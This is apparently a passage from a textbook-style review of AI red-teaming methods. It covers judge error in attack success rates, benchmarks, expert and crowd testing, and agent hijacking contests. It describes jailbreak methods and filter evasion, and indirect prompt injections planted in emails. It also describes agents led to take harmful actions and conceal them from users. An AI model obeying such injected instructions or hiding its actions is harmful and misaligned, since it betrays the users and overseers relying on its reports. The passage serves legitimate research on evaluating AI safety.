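α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two systems in the table, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5, as they should.

Researchers have to estimate TPR and FPR from human-labelled replies, separately for each target. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and comparisons can deteriorate sharply as the judge gets worse. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies any random error in the measured rate. An error of two percentage points becomes 3.3 points when the difference is 0.6, and 20 points when it is 0.1.

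### Standard requests and standard judges

In 2024, two benchmarks tried to make success rates more comparable by giving all testers the same requests and the same judge. One of them, *HarmBench* (2024), aimed to cover a broad range of harms, keep test conditions comparable and measure success reliably. Its first evaluation ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's judge as a classifier trained to approximate human verdicts, which it matches about as well as GPT-4 does.

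HarmBench also fixed the length of the target's replies, because its developers had found that longer replies lowered success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues see this as a sign of a faulty judge. Unless the model retracts its answer, extra text at the end can hardly make a harmful answer harmless.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) examines jailbreaks that get the model to comply but produce nothing of use. A tester might trick the library's chatbot into reviewing an imaginary novel and get three paragraphs of gibberish. A judge that only looks for a refusal would count this as a success. The paper's StrongREJECT benchmark contains requests for specific harmful information, and its judge scores how much useful information the reply provides. The paper found that earlier judges had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work, partly because jailbreaks that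 get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT use different success criteria, so their attack success rates for the same attack may differ. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even within one benchmark, a standard procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same judge may make more mistakes on one model than on another.

For example, in their eight-judge comparison, Wan and colleagues ran a GCG attack with the same 520 requests on Llama-2 and on Llama-3, whose replies were described earlier. The table compares the human labels with the HarmBench classifier's verdicts.

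| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by the human annotator | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 17 | 10 |
| False alarms by the classifier | 6 | 0 |
| Success rate according to the classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |

The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, but the human annotator found almost no difference. Of the 16 Llama-3 failures that the classifier missed, 14 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had flagged refusals for mentioning bombs, gave Llama-3 the higher attack success rate, at 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama-2. With so few failures, the HarmBench classifier's gap could be due to chance. Six of the eight judges placed the two models within a percentage point of each other.

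Large differences depended less on the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the model's internal activations so that it can no longer refuse properly. Under all eight judges, this attack's success rate was 58 to 91 points higher than GCG's. A poor judge may therefore be able to distinguish a very effective attack from a weak one, but not to rank two models with rates of 4% and 5%.

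### How far to trust automatic judges

Researchers usually check a judge against a small set of human labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a check in which three experts labelled 100 pairs of requests and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict most often, in 88% of cases. The researchers still chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it raised the fewest false alarms. This was sensible, but about 50 harmless replies are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if a judge flagged none of them, by the rule of three it could still wrongly flag up to 6% of harmless replies overall.

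*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check, which compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger model, Gemma-27-B. An accuracy of 55% on a balanced set means that TPR − FPR is only 0.1, so the correction formula would be almost useless.

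However, people labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. At least one judge had therefore misjudged every harmless reply in the set, and the easy refusals were mostly missing. Judges look much better on an unfiltered set. The eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared were unanimous on 928 of 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 failures that the annotator found.

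False alarms also accumulate when an attack gets many tries, as in the earlier example of 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a request had the highest success rate. It fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed. This adjustment removes false alarms but can't account for missed failures, because nobody labelled the replies the first judge passed. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

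For some requests in the same study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so using a panel instead of a single judge would not have corrected the error.

High agreement can also come from a lopsided test. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, a small single-author preprint, had three judge models decide whether a weak target had failed at reasoning, following instructions or using tools. One task asked for a summary in exactly three sentences that also gave a detailed explanation. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of replies, yet their Cohen's kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. Kappa compares the observed agreement P_o with P_e, the agreement to expect by chance if each judge kept its usual share of passes and fails but ignored what it was reading:

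κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Khandelwal reports 45 test prompts, but the agreement figures fit 30, the size of the pilot study. Two of the judges each passed three of the 30 replies, but never the same one, so they agreed only on the 24 that both failed, or 80%. Two judges who each passed three replies at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or −0.11.

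The judges agreed because nearly every reply was a failure. The low kappa doesn't prove that they were bad, since it depends on a handful of close calls. Their 80% agreement doesn't prove that they were good either, since a judge that failed every reply without reading it would have agreed with each of them 90% of the time.

Harmless replies can also outnumber harmful ones. In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier agreed with the human annotator on about 92% of replies, with a kappa of 0.21, which is less than the 95% agreement it would have reached by labeling every reply harmless.

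### Checking the failures by hand

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, checked how many machine-reported failures were real in two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They began with 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, and each model refused more than 95% of them. A program then produced 1,836 variants through changes such as word replacement and paraphrasing. The researchers recorded a possible failure when a model had refused the original request but a majority of three judges found that it complied with a variant. Three people reviewed all 312 possible failures and confirmed 19, or 6.1%.

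Only 88 of the 312 variants clearly kept the harmful intent of the original request. Another 159 clearly did not, and the reviewers couldn't settle the rest. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 134 had kept the intent. The proportions differ because a well-behaved model will answer a request that has become harmless, so harmless variants are overrepresented among the apparent failures. Checking only a general sample of variants would have missed this.

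The judges also misclassified replies. The reviewers looked at the replies to 135 variants that had kept, or might have kept, their harmful intent, and decided that 94 of the replies did not really comply.

When the researchers sent each of the 312 variants four more times, the judges again reported compliance in about 80% of cases. Repeating the test didn't expose the false alarms, because the model will presumably keep answering a question that has become harmless.

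The manual check also changed the comparison between the models. The judges had reported 126 failures for Claude Opus 4.8 and 186 for GPT-5.5, which made GPT-5.5 look clearly worse. The reviewers confirmed only 8 for Claude and 11 for GPT-5.5. These failures came from 6 of 84 original requests for Claude and 5 of 83 for GPT-5.5, so counting requests instead of failures reverses the order. The numbers are too small to support either ranking. The true total may also be higher than the 19 confirmed failures, because nobody checked the replies that the judges had passed. The reviewers also agreed with each other only moderately.

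### When no rate is needed

Moshood and colleagues could still draw conclusions from 19 confirmed failures because they were testing specific claims from the models' system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's behaviour and safety tests. The benchmark's requests covered nine claims that a wrong response could contradict, and the 19 failures contradicted six of them. One confirmed failure is enough to contradict such a claim, as it was for the claim that the library's chatbot never invents a book.

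Chouldechova and colleagues note that many red teams only want an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. They accept this use of red teaming. Their argument is about attack success rates that someone might compare.

Testers who only need to show that a failure exists still need a sound criterion for success. One of the contradicted claims, from a passage about Claude's results on a particular test of social bias, is that the model's habit of abstaining does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. As a counterexample, the researchers cited a list of slurs that the model wrote in response to a different request. Anthropic could reply that the claim was only about that test.

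*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also criticizes Chouldechova and colleagues' diagnosis as qualitative. The paper says they explain why comparisons fail, but don't measure how much evidence is lost or separate the problems that more data would solve from those it wouldn't. This criticism is largely fair, although the judge-error formula does give the size of one bias once somebody has measured the judge's error rates. The formula also identifies a problem that more requests won't solve.

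For researchers who do want to compare rates, Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Say exactly what the rate is meant to measure, for instance by writing out the threat model.
2. Make sure that the quantities match, and that a difference between them would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that a model which complied with each base request really would be doing something wrong.
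4. Report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack, and correct the results if they differ much.

Wan and colleagues found that most of the field does not yet meet the first of these. Only five of the 76 papers they reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They also ask researchers to publish the judge's instructions, version and cut-off score. In their experiment, one judge rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

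Researchers can rarely correct a flawed comparison after publication unless the original team kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

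## Expert probing

Expert red teaming usually produces a list of failures instead of a success rate. A developer gives a model to a few people who know a subject well, or who are good at breaking software, and asks them to look for trouble. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has worked with outside experts in this way since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. Microsoft's red team works inside the company. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of them in detail. (Paid crowds and prize contests bring in far more people, usually with less specialised knowledge.)

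### Planning the engagement

The developer first needs a threat model. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking what could go wrong, who would suffer, and who or what would cause it. The developer's own staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results. Outside experts then add to these areas or narrow them. Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it. In its experience, this leads to more useful findings than starting with a list of attacks.

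Suppose the library's chatbot now looks up every author in the catalogue before it shows a recommendation. It must still never invent a book. The library mainly worries that a reading group will choose a novel for next month and then be unable to find a copy because the book doesn't exist. Nobody in this threat model means any harm. Because the reading groups like foreign fiction, the library asks a translator of Hungarian novels to test the chatbot for two days, along with a children's librarian and a security specialist.

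The choice of experts largely determines which failures they can find. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Without the translator, the library would probably have tested only books written in English.

The developer also has to decide which version of the model the experts will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

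| Version | What experts can learn from it | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restricts it | It is harder to use and may understate the final model's abilities |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether its trained refusals hold | It is less safe than the planned product |
| Unreleased model with all its safeguards | Whether refusals and filters work together | It may lack the monitoring and account bans of the real service |
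| Released product | What users actually get | Users already have it |

The library gives its testers the chatbot both with and without the catalogue check, so they can see every book the model invents and which of these the check would let through to a patron.

The instructions can be loose or strict. OpenAI often lets experts explore freely when it wants to discover new risks. When it already knows what it is looking for, it may prescribe the topics, threat models and reporting format. The library tells its testers only that the chatbot must not invent books, how the catalogue check works, and what to record.

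### Probing and keeping records

The translator begins with authors she knows, and the chatbot does well. She then asks for the English edition of a Hungarian novel that nobody has translated. The chatbot makes up an English title, a translator's name and a year of publication. Most readers would believe the reply, because the author and the original novel are real. The reply also passes the catalogue check, which covers only the author's name, because the library owns two of his other books.

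She now changes one thing at a time to find out what causes the failure. The chatbot handles novels that have been translated, and authors who have never appeared in English, without trouble. It mostly goes wrong when an author has some books in English but not the one she asked for. She asks her original question in ten new conversations, and the chatbot invents an edition in seven of them.

A lot of knowledge about attacks comes from this kind of tinkering. Lin and colleagues say that people have found various attack strategies by trial and error, and cite *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study of practitioners by Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023). Lin and colleagues argue that these strategies, though they look ad hoc, all exploit basic abilities that models acquire in training, such as following instructions. If they are right, an expert who understands why one trick worked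 may be able to guess where another will work.

OpenAI usually asks its experts to record the exact prompt and reply, the type of problem, how serious it is and how they decided that. The translator's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Final chatbot, catalogue check on |
| Request | English edition of a Hungarian novel that has none |
| Reply | Invented title, translator and year |
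| Frequency | 7 of 10 fresh conversations |
| Type | Invented book |
| Severity | Medium |
| Reason | Wastes a reading group's time, and a patron is unlikely to notice the error. Nobody is in danger. |

The children's librarian might have called this a minor problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the severity of an ordinary security flaw is usually easy to assess, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful at all. With a written reason, the library can at least compare the two gradings.

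### Turning a finding into a test

After an engagement, the developer has to decide whether each finding breaks one of its rules. Sometimes no rule applies, and the developer has to write one. For example, the library might have to decide whether a real translation credited to the wrong translator counts as an invented book.

A single prompt is a poor test because a developer could fix that prompt and nothing else. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the experts' examples. Another GPT-4 program then checked whether the system had refused each improper request or rewritten it acceptably before generating an image.

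The library asks the translator to pick 40 untranslated novels at random from a long list, all by writers with other books in English. She adds 40 novels that do have an English edition, to check whether the chatbot avoids inventing translations by denying that any exist. The chatbot invents an English edition for 26 of the untranslated novels and makes no mistakes on the translated ones.

The developer connects the chatbot to a database of translations and runs the test again. This time it invents nothing, though by the rule of three its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 7.5%. The chatbot also says that 6 of the 40 real translations don't exist, because they are missing from the database.

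Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can create new problems like this one. They recommend several rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. The library therefore has the developer correct the database, reruns all 80 questions, and invites the translator back for an afternoon. This time she asks about short stories, and the chatbot invents an anthology. The 80 questions missed this failure because they were all about novels.

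### What experts have found

Some findings surprise the developer. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could read and write encoded text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encode a message for another to decode.

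Other experts have tested a developer's existing defences. Those testing DALL-E 2 got past its filter for sexual images by describing things that merely look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

Microsoft's cases show how varied the work can be. In one, the team found an outdated component in a video-processing product that let an attacker reach the company's internal systems with a specially made video file. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. The flaw was outside the language model, so testing the model would not have revealed it.

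In another case, the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a relative and someone who talked of self-harm. It isn't obvious which replies should count as failures in such conversations, so the team is writing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky replies and grade the possible harm to the user.

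In a third case, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labelled the people by hand. This gives a usable estimate of how often the generator draws the secretary as a woman for a given prompt, but not for office scenes in general, because the testers chose the prompts themselves.

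Likewise, neither the translator's seven in ten nor the 26 in 40 is the failure rate that patrons would see. The first applies only to one question about one novel, and the second only to a kind of novel that the library chose because the chatbot handled it badly.

### Judging a technical answer

Microsoft's team found that a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. The model was less reliable on replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team had to ask specialists whether a reply was dangerous.

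A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much difference a specialist can make. Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Experts gave Astra a widely used web browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised it but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. An automatic judge that checked only whether the attack worked would have recorded a success after 29 hours.

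In the second example, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra without its usual refusals. One reply was the first SecureBio had seen receive full marks on both criteria of an evaluation. Its experts read the reply and doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable, and they left open whether it would work in practice.

Experts can be wrong too, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need to know more to judge how risky an answer is. Eventually, very few people may be qualified to grade a model's best answers in their field, which would make a second opinion hard to get.

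### Four outside teams and GPT-6 Astra

Four private red-teaming organisations used human testers and automated tools to search for jailbreaks in Astra. They had worked on earlier OpenAI models and knew the company's policies and safeguards. They also had grey-box access, meaning they could see some of the system's inner workings. When an attack failed, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked it, which an ordinary user can't.

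OpenAI graded each jailbreak first on how much forbidden behaviour it made possible, and then on how much it reduced the model's abilities. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured both with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Grading the loss of ability keeps OpenAI from giving full credit to the empty jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues describe.

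The four organisations found no jailbreak that met these criteria. This result is favourable to OpenAI but narrower than finding no jailbreaks at all. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of testers, the hours they worked or how many lesser jailbreaks they found.

OpenAI's largely automated internal searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software. These searches could use the model's private reasoning and the written policies behind its safeguards, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI says it has added protections against the new jailbreaks and continues to test them. It also tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and found no important case where Astra did worse than before.

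The internal and external searches differed in method and access, so their results don't contradict each other. But someone who read only the four outside teams' results would get too favourable an impression of Astra.

### Expert time as a measure

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is completely secure, so defenders should try to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. OpenAI takes a similar view of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without changes. It thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and wants finding one to take attackers considerable time and effort.

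If that is the aim, the hours an expert needs to find a failure would be a natural measure of progress. Suppose a skilled team breaks one model in 5 hours and its successor in 50. A record of only whether each model failed would show no difference, even though the second was harder to break.

Time can also give some meaning to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a team finds failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it finds none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

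λ ≈ 3/T,

which is the rule of three with hours in place of questions. If a team searches for 120 hours and finds nothing, its rate is probably below one failure per 40 hours.

However, people don't search at a constant rate. They may try their best ideas on the first day and run out by the third, or spend a week learning how the safeguards work and then find four flaws in an hour. The limit also applies only to this team with this level of access. A team that can see which filter blocked it should need less time than one that sees only a refusal.

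Results are also hard to compare between models because the testers change too. A difference may come from the teams if a developer hires a new one for each model, and a team that is hired again will have improved since the last model. OpenAI says that its long relationships with outside testers let the testers refine their methods from one model to the next. If such a team takes 20 hours to break an old model and later takes 20 hours to break a new one, the new one is probably harder to break.

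OpenAI reports hours for part of its own jailbreak testing, but they measure computing time. One portion took an estimated 200,000 hours on graphics processors, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. This figure is a poor guide to how long a person would need.

Testing time varied from thirty minutes to two weeks among the exercises in a recent review, described next.

### How instructions steer a search

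If the library had told the translator to look for invented sequels, she might never have asked about translations. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 of which were automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm. One told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories.

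The researchers then ran an experiment with language models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had given to human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) and at three levels of detail, which named the area alone, a subarea, or a specific harm. This produced 45 sets.

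An attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each set and revised them automatically. The researchers sent all the prompts to five target models, for 22,500 attacks. After they discarded faulty replies, 20,812 remained. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad area / subarea / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
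| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

On average, instructions that named a subarea had the lowest success rate. The average rose again for specific harms only because of psychological harm, where the rate went from 16.0% for a subarea to 22.7% for a specific harm. In the other two areas, the success rate fell each time the instructions became more specific. Some targets strongly resisted requests about a notorious danger, while vaguer instructions led to prompts that succeeded more often.

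Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected success. In their statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These estimates are rough because the experiment covered only three areas and five targets. The main patterns remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model as the attacker, and then with that model as the target.

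The results for examples and definitions are weaker than they look. The researchers compared instructions that already had them with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing them. Every version of the same original was alike in this respect, so the comparison rests on five documents that also differ in many other ways, no matter how many attacks the researchers ran.

Vague instructions may also lead an attacker to write milder requests, the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe. A higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean better red teaming. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their rates combine harms of different severity.

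No people took part in the experiment, and the researchers hope it will encourage studies that include them. An experienced expert may pay less attention to the wording of her instructions than a language model does. Still, telling people where to look probably affects what they find, and a report of few failures in some area means little if nobody asked the testers to look there. An earlier paper by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues lists questions to help organisers think through such choices in advance.

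### Why so little is public

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a jailbreak few people know about could help criminals use it. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, because the full version contains information that attackers could use. It also withheld the biological scenarios it had used in planning, though it showed them to selected outsiders. When describing the browser test, it left out the product's name and the details of the attack, because the flaws might not have been fixed yet.

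Secrecy makes the results hard to check, especially since the developer often chooses the testers, sets the criteria and writes the public account. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside experts make a risk assessment more trustworthy by reducing real or apparent conflicts of interest. They also say that experts can still have a conflict, because seeing a model early may give them an advantage in their own research or business. This could make them reluctant to upset the developer.

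The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weak one to withhold the number of testers or the hours they spent. Ahmad and colleagues themselves list details a developer might publish, such as the versions tested, the dates, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples that influenced decisions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers who can't release their instructions should at least describe them, including their length and whether they define harm. The library could report that a translator was told to look for invented books of any kind, spent two days on its chatbot, and found one failure that she could reproduce in seven of ten conversations.

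## Crowdworkers and public competitions

A few experts can try only a limited number of ideas in two days, so developers who want thousands of attacks hire crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, or hold contests with prizes. A large group produces more varied attacks and enough results to compare models, but participants tend to do whatever earns them the most.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

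In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the largest in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project had 2.7 billion.

Each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the assistant gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one, so the worker had two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. Anthropic used these choices to train a *preference model*, a program that scores how harmless a reply is. Nearly half of the attacks were on a single model because Anthropic needed so many comparisons for this training.

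At the end, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by their account about 35% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also recorded the lowest harmlessness score among the assistant's replies. They assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell the workers which model they had.

### Four versions of one assistant

Ganguli and colleagues tested four versions of the assistant, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

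| Version | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model sees one sample conversation that shows it how to chat | Baseline |
| Prompted | The model sees 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to break as the plain version |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and the worker sees the two that the preference model rates least harmful | Hardest to break |
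| Human feedback | Anthropic trains the prompted model to write replies that the preference model rates highly | Harder to break as the model gets larger, going by the harmlessness score |

For the first three versions, size made no clear difference.

Prompting worked much better on a benchmark than against crowdworkers. Anthropic had earlier found the same kind of prompting surprisingly effective at making replies less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a static benchmark, especially with the largest model. Against crowdworkers it barely helped, and at 52 billion parameters the prompted version had worse harmlessness scores than the plain one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's prompts were less adversarial than a conversation with a person trying to cause trouble. Part of the gap may also arise because the benchmark measured toxic language, while the workers could count anything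 they considered harmful.

Rejection sampling lets the defender benefit from repeated tries. Suppose half of the model's replies to a question are harmful, and the preference model ranks replies perfectly. The worker sees a harmful reply only if at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which happens about once in 3,900 turns. With two unfiltered replies, at least one would be harmful 75% of the time. However, Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection sampling model often stayed harmless by being evasive, which would make it less useful.

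The finding about human feedback is less certain because the harmlessness scores improved with model size, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend. Anthropic had also trained this version to get high scores from a preference model of the same kind as the one that produced the harmlessness scores. A high score therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but not necessarily that people would find the replies less harmful.

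People didn't agree very well about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale as the original worker. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was 0.32 for the four of them. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted only whether a rating was at least 3, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker who had made the attack. The instructions hadn't defined "harmful", so everyone used their own idea of it.

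### What the crowd didn't try

About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Ganguli and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with a statistical model that adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the website used to hire the worker. The main results held, which makes the comparison between versions more credible, but the adjustment cannot add attacks that people might have thought of if the work had been spread more evenly.

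Some workers saved time with a template. They asked for a word that began with a given letter and insulted a given group, then changed the letter or the group and asked again. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they had good reason to work quickly.

The attacks still covered a wide range of topics, and a small team might not have thought of them all. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common topics in a sample that the reviewers labelled, but attacks about lying, cheating and similar misconduct succeeded relatively often. One group of 916 attacks tried to get personal information, and the assistant sometimes gave an address that didn't exist. A few people asked about cruelty to animals.

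Even so, the data had large gaps. Nobody tried to get the assistant to write harmful software, although its training had included computer code. Anthropic's staff found that the version trained with human feedback would behave badly when they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no successful attacks of this type. None of the 115 workers who completed a survey about themselves was under 25, so a similar crowd might not have included the library's teenager who wants a funny screenshot.

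Other workers asked the model how to make bombs or drugs. Anthropic didn't know whether these workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and suggested leaving such topics to specialist organisations.

### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In August 2023, the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas invited visitors to attack language models. In the White House article *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of this kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight organisations that supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

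According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes and could choose from a board of 21 tasks of varying difficulty. Seven judges scored the results, and winners received a graphics card.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, report 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations. Users submitted 6,384 results, and the judges accepted 2,702. That is an acceptance rate of 42.3%, although the slides give 45.39%.

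The percentage of submissions that judges accepted would be a poor estimate of how often the models failed. People submit a result when they think they have succeeded, so the percentage depends partly on how well contestants understood the task. Judges accepted only about 15 results for every 100 conversations. Contestants also had 50 minutes and a free choice of tasks, so they had good reason to start with the easy ones.

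The organisers changed the task the following year. Participants in 2023 looked for one-off prompts that worked on several models, while those in 2024 concentrated on reporting flaws in a single model, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Contests to hijack an agent

More recent contests have targeted *agents*, language models that can use tools to take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Many of the attacks are *indirect prompt injections*, which hide instructions in something the agent will read, like the scam email that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. If the library had an agent that read publishers' emails and ordered books, a publisher could add a line to its newsletter telling the agent to order fifty copies of a novel.

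*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The average success rate was 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation with an agent and 27.1% for indirect attacks, made through material the agent read. The Claude models had the lowest rates, but contestants eventually succeeded against every model on every behaviour they tested.

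A second contest also required the agent to hide what it had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that users mostly read only an agent's final message. In one scenario, the attacker wants the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model checked whether the final message revealed the action.

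This contest had a prize pool of $40,000. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Which company developed a model seemed to matter more to this rate than the model's general ability. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science benchmark, but attempts on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time.

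These rates would be much higher if they included harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and hid it well enough to count in roughly half of those cases. A library that didn't want fifty copies of a novel would care about the 16% rate, even if the agent reported the order.

Other conditions made attacks easier than they would usually be in practice. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to turn off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often agents are hijacked in real use.

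The organisers plan to repeat the contest regularly with new scenarios and models, because old attacks soon become a poor test. Developers have started to include such contests in their safety testing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the contest among the outside tests run on its Beam model before release, along with a public programme that pays people for finding prompt injections.

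### Per attempt, per person or per target

The table divides each event's successes by the number of attempts and by the number of people.

| Event | People | Attempts | Successes | Per 100 attempts | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 324 | 38,961 | about 13,600 | 35 | 42 |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 | 2,702 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Agent contest, 2025 | about 2,000 | about 1.8 million | about 62,000 | 3.4 | 31 |
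| Hidden-action contest | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2 | 19 |

The falling rate per attempt doesn't show that models became safer, because the events defined attempts and judged success differently. An attempt was a whole conversation in the first two events, but a single trial of one attack in the last. Anthropic's workers judged their own success, a panel judged it at DEF CON, and the agent contests relied mainly on software.

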